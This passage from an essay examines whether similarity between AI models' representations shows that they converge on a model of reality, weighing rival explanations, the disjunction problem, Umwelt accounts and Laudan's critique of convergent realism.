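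One commenter replied that the two hypotheses may hardly differ, because the pressures that matter most, to predict accurately and to use little time and memory, apply to practically every learner. The standard classifiers are a problem for this reply, because they were also under pressure to predict accurately, yet they learned concepts that matched ours on ordinary photographs but not on slightly altered ones. Similarity scores computed only on ordinary photographs would miss this difference. Repeating the comparisons between vision and language models on altered pictures would show how much of their coarse agreement remains.

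## Whether agreement between models shows a model of reality

Similarity scores compare models with each other and never with the world, so no score can show directly that models approach a model of reality. Huh and colleagues reach that conclusion through an argument with three steps:

1. Models that learned from different data represent the same items in similar ways.
2. The best explanation is that all the data come from one world.
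3. The models therefore represent that world.

Isola told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". Philosophers call this kind of argument an inference to the best explanation. It fails if another explanation accounts for the agreement equally well. Its conclusion also can't be more detailed than the agreement itself, and vision and language models agree mainly about broad categories, so the argument can at most show that they share a model of those categories.

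Models can also agree without being accurate. Two clocks set by the same slow church clock will agree and both be wrong. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, therefore split the platonic hypothesis into five theses: models share a structure, the shared part is growing, it is accurate, its accuracy is growing, and it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They accept that models share a structure, reject the claim about fundamental reality, and take no position on the other three.

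### Rival explanations of agreement

Several causes besides a common world could produce some of the agreement between models, and they could all act together with it. The useful tests therefore remove one cause and measure how much agreement remains.

| Rival explanation | Observation that would favour a common world |
|---|---|
| Overlapping web data | Models whose training data come from unrelated sources agree just as much |
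| Text written by people who see | Models agree about things that nobody can perceive |
| Researchers' shared preferences | Equally capable networks that nobody designed to resemble people agree too |
| Common hardware | So do designs that run poorly on today's chips |
| Common shortcuts | Agreement survives on items that break the accidental clue |

Koepke and colleagues expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree about broad categories. A web page about a beach holiday can supply photographs to one model and sentences to another, so both learn from the same writer's choice of what belongs together. The test items can have the same problem. Efros told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design.

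The language models trained on one language each shared little text, but their representations still matched after a rotation, so shared sentences can't fully explain the match. Shared subject matter could still explain some of it, because encyclopedias and newspapers in different languages cover many of the same subjects. A stricter test would compare a vision model trained on footage from fixed street cameras with a language model trained on books older than photography, using things that appear in both, such as horses, trees and rain.

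The role of human perception is harder to remove. Ramidi and Scharp quote the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who points out that people describing a hike use words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping" because they experience those things together. On this account, the world causes the agreement between models, but only through human experience. Human perception also shapes photographs. Ordinary cameras record the wavelengths people can see, photographers usually hold them at eye level, and image compression discards details people rarely notice.

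A good test would compare models that learned from two different instruments, neither of which records anything people perceive. Comparing a language model with a model trained on ultraviolet images wouldn't settle the matter, because disagreement could simply mean that the text omits what the camera records. Models of the forces between atoms come close to the better test. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven of them organise atomic environments in similar ways and preserve the trends of the periodic table. Nobody sees atomic environments, so human vision can't explain this similarity. However, such models usually learn from density functional theory, so their agreement may reflect that approximation rather than nature.

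*The Platonic Universe* (Duraphe, 2026) proposes testing whether models that become more alike also better represent the physical parameters astronomers already use to describe galaxies. This test would compare the models with something other than each other, which the similarity surveys never did.

Huh and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that models agree because their developers share preferences and hardware. The brain is some evidence against both explanations, although it shares only a small core with networks. Ramidi and Scharp add that common training methods may give every model's vectors a similar overall shape, much as a ZIP archive gives different files the same format. Calibration by shuffling largely rules this out, because shuffling preserves that shape.

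Shortcuts are different, because they can reflect real patterns in the world. Cows often stand on grass, so a vision model that recognises them by the green background may agree with a language model that places "cow" near "meadow". In a talk announced on Meetup, Robert Adragna argues that a model must recognise a concept in all its possible appearances to truly represent reality, which he considers infeasible at scale. But the PMI kernel should place cows near grass, since the two occur together. A model that relies on the shortcut could therefore be right about the statistics and still have a poor concept of a cow.

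The common cause could also be something other than the physical world. In Balestriero and LeCun's account, a representation "belongs to the world" if training pairs two observations of the same scene, but their theorem holds for any state that the pairs track. If a text model were trained on pairs of articles from the same newspaper, and an image model on pairs of photographs from the same newspaper, both could learn to represent newspapers, and they would agree because of editors' decisions.

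### Relations without ideal objects

*Reality and Practice* (2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the measurements and the use of kernels but rejects the Platonic framing. A kernel measures only how similar items are to each other, and the PMI result concerns only how often events occur together. Neither requires ideal forms, such as an ideal dog that actual dogs imperfectly copy.

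The paper offers an alternative based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful compressions held together by family resemblance. Chess, football and solitaire are all games, but it is hard to name one feature that makes them so. On this view, vision and language match because human practice connects them, within limits set by physics. The geometry that models share reflects those practices at one point in time, and the practices keep changing.

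The objection to ideal objects is correct but barely affects the hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues use "reality" to mean the ordinary world. The claim about human practice is more interesting because researchers could test it. In 2006, astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet. A language model trained on later text might place "Pluto" farther from "Neptune", although Pluto had not changed. Measuring how many categories move like this, and how far, would help show how much of the shared geometry comes from human practice.

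### What a representation is about

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that moving from the claim that models agree to the claim that they represent reality changes the meaning of "representation". Engineers use the word for any internal encoding that a model can work with. Philosophers usually require a representation to be about something, so that it can also be wrong. Similarity scores compare representations only in the engineers' sense, so a high score is not enough to show that models represent reality in the philosophers' sense.

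The philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem illustrates the difference. Suppose a state in a vision model becomes active for 100 pictures of dogs and for 5 pictures of horses in poor light. The model made five mistakes if the state means "dog", but none if it means "dog, or horse in poor light". The activity is the same in both cases, so we can't use correlations between the state and the pictures to decide which meaning is right. If a second model had exactly the same activity, the two would get a perfect similarity score, but we still wouldn't know what the state means in either model.

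A dog reflects light, a camera records the light, and a file stores the pixel values. A model's state correlates with all three, so correlation alone also can't show which one it represents. The problem is worse in Huh and colleagues' idealised world, where observation is bijective. Each event has its own picture, so the PMI table for events is identical to the table for pictures. The assumption of bijectivity makes different models' kernels match, but it also prevents a kernel from showing whether a model represents dogs or pictures of dogs.

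Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does. Teleosemantics, a view associated with Ruth Millikan, ties a state's content to its function. In its classical form, evolution supplies the function, so a state means "dog" if animals evolved to use it in dealing with dogs. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a problem for this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on the classical view its states have no content. Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics allows Swampman's states to gain content as he learns from success and failure. Neural networks could acquire content in the same way.

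To settle the dog question, researchers would then have to find out which later parts of the network use the state, and whether those parts succeed only when there is a dog. Some transfer experiments provide part of this evidence. When one language model is given another's vector for "France" and answers "Paris", its later layers evidently use that vector much as they would use the model's own. This is better evidence of what the vector is about than a matching kernel, but it doesn't show whether the vector is about the country or about sentences that mention it.

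Landau and Keren also present the corrections by Gröger and colleagues as a practical consequence of the disjunction problem, but the corrections address a different problem. They calibrate similarity scores to remove similarity due to chance, and the disjunction problem would remain even if every calibrated score were 1.

### One world or many Umwelten

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) held that every living creature inhabits its own world, which he called its *Umwelt*. Feiten (2022) explains in *Jakob von Uexküll’s Concept of Umwelt* that the creature's body, behaviour and environment largely determine this world. A tick's *Umwelt* contains differences in warmth, and a bat's contains echoes.

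Koepke and colleagues apply the idea of an Umwelt, the world as a particular organism perceives it, to images and text. Models trained on each would have Umwelten that share broad categories but arrange the details differently. On this view, a similarity score measures how well one model's representation can be translated into the other's, rather than how close both are to a common one. The abstract of Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (April 2026) suggests that models may learn "equally rich representations of the world, just not the same one".

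Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, extend this account to brains. They argue that systems agree to the extent that they developed under the same constraints, such as an animal's senses, goals and energy supply or a network's architecture, data and training objective. Some representations might still be universal, such as that of a solid obstacle, which echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can all reveal. They would be universal because the constraints overlap, not because every system approaches one best model of the world.

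The two accounts make different predictions about what systems don't share. In the Anna Karenina scenario, the differences are each system's own errors. Bosch and colleagues expect them to be systematic and often useful. For example, bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, and many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely more on shape. Koepke and colleagues found that vision models and language models each agree among themselves about fine detail, but not with each other. Random errors would not produce that pattern, so the results fit Bosch and colleagues' prediction.

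This evidence doesn't refute Huh and colleagues, who already allow for differences between systems that receive different information or perform narrow tasks, and ticks and bats do both. To decide between the accounts, researchers would need to test whether the systematic differences shrink as general-purpose models get richer input and more capacity. Bosch and colleagues expect some differences to remain, and argue that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not represent the world as people do. So far, better language models don't clearly agree more with vision models about very close neighbours, which favours the Umwelt account. But that test used short captions and didn't pair the better language models with a better vision model.

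The Umwelt account is compatible with a single real world. A road map and a geological map of the same valley can both be accurate, even though two places joined by a road may sit on different kinds of rock. Models could therefore represent reality well without converging.

### Convergent realism

Huh and colleagues make an argument similar to the main one for convergent realism, the view that science is approaching the truth. Scientific theories predict a great deal correctly, and Hilary Putnam argued that this would be a miracle unless the theories were at least roughly true and the things they describe existed.

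Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, checked this argument against the history of science and found that success and truth often come apart:

- **Successful theories about things that don't exist.** In the 1830s and 1840s, physicists used an electrical fluid to explain why oppositely charged bodies attract each other and how the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, behaves. There is no such fluid.
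- **Unsuccessful theories about things that do.** The atomic theory of the eighteenth century did so badly that most chemists abandoned it. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents failed for about thirty years before a modified version became standard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes the broader argument, the pessimistic induction, that we should expect today's successful theories to be false because so many past ones were. Similarly, accurate predictions don't guarantee that a neural network's internal states correspond to real things, even if all the best networks have similar states.

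Structural realists reply to Laudan that science can get the relations right even when it is wrong about the objects. Their example is Augustin Fresnel, who used a theory of the aether to derive equations for how light reflects. Physicists kept the equations after they gave up the aether. This reply suits the platonic hypothesis well because a kernel contains only relations, so it could get those right even if no individual part of a network stood for a real thing.

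### How much criticism the modest reading escapes

In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Huh and colleagues make a smaller claim than the title suggests. If events are only labels for observations, the joint distribution of those labels can itself be "the platonic reality". They think this may even be closer to Plato's intent, since some scholars read the allegory of the cave as rejecting any true state of the world.

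This reading avoids most of the objections that Ramidi and Scharp raise. They point out that English and Portuguese text both place "dragon" near the words for "serpent" and "monster", and that pictures of dragons also resemble pictures of serpents and monsters, although dragons don't exist. This is no problem if the hypothesis is only about what occurs together in the data, because dragons and serpents do appear together in stories and paintings. Another objection is that some words partly describe us. For example, after one hand has been in warm water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Even so, "hot" and "cold" can still have stable patterns of use.

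Ramidi and Scharp also use Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". In their version, an object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colours swapped. One can define green in terms of grue and bleen, even though green seems more basic. Agreement between models about green things therefore doesn't show that green is a fundamental category, and the modest reading doesn't include that claim. The modest reading also avoids Laudan's objection about things that don't exist, and it is very close to the relational view in *Reality and Practice*.

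The rival explanations remain a problem. If the events are whatever the web records, their distribution depends on what people notice, photograph and copy, and "reality" is a misleading name for it. The Umwelt objection also remains, because images and text that record different distinctions can have different distributions. The disjunction problem becomes less serious, because a model can match a table of co-occurrences without having a state that means "dog" rather than "picture of a dog". The problem returns if one claims that the model represents the distribution in the philosophers' sense.

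The modest reading also supports only some of the consequences that Huh and colleagues draw from convergence. They expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them, which follows if models approach the statistics of their data. They also suggest that larger models may state fewer falsehoods if the data are diverse and lose little information. Stating fewer falsehoods requires more than matching statistics. Suppose most texts about Einstein's schooldays repeat the myth that he failed mathematics. Two models could learn the statistics of those texts perfectly, agree with each other, and still associate him with failing mathematics. To correct the myth, a model would have to give his school records more weight than the texts that contradict them.
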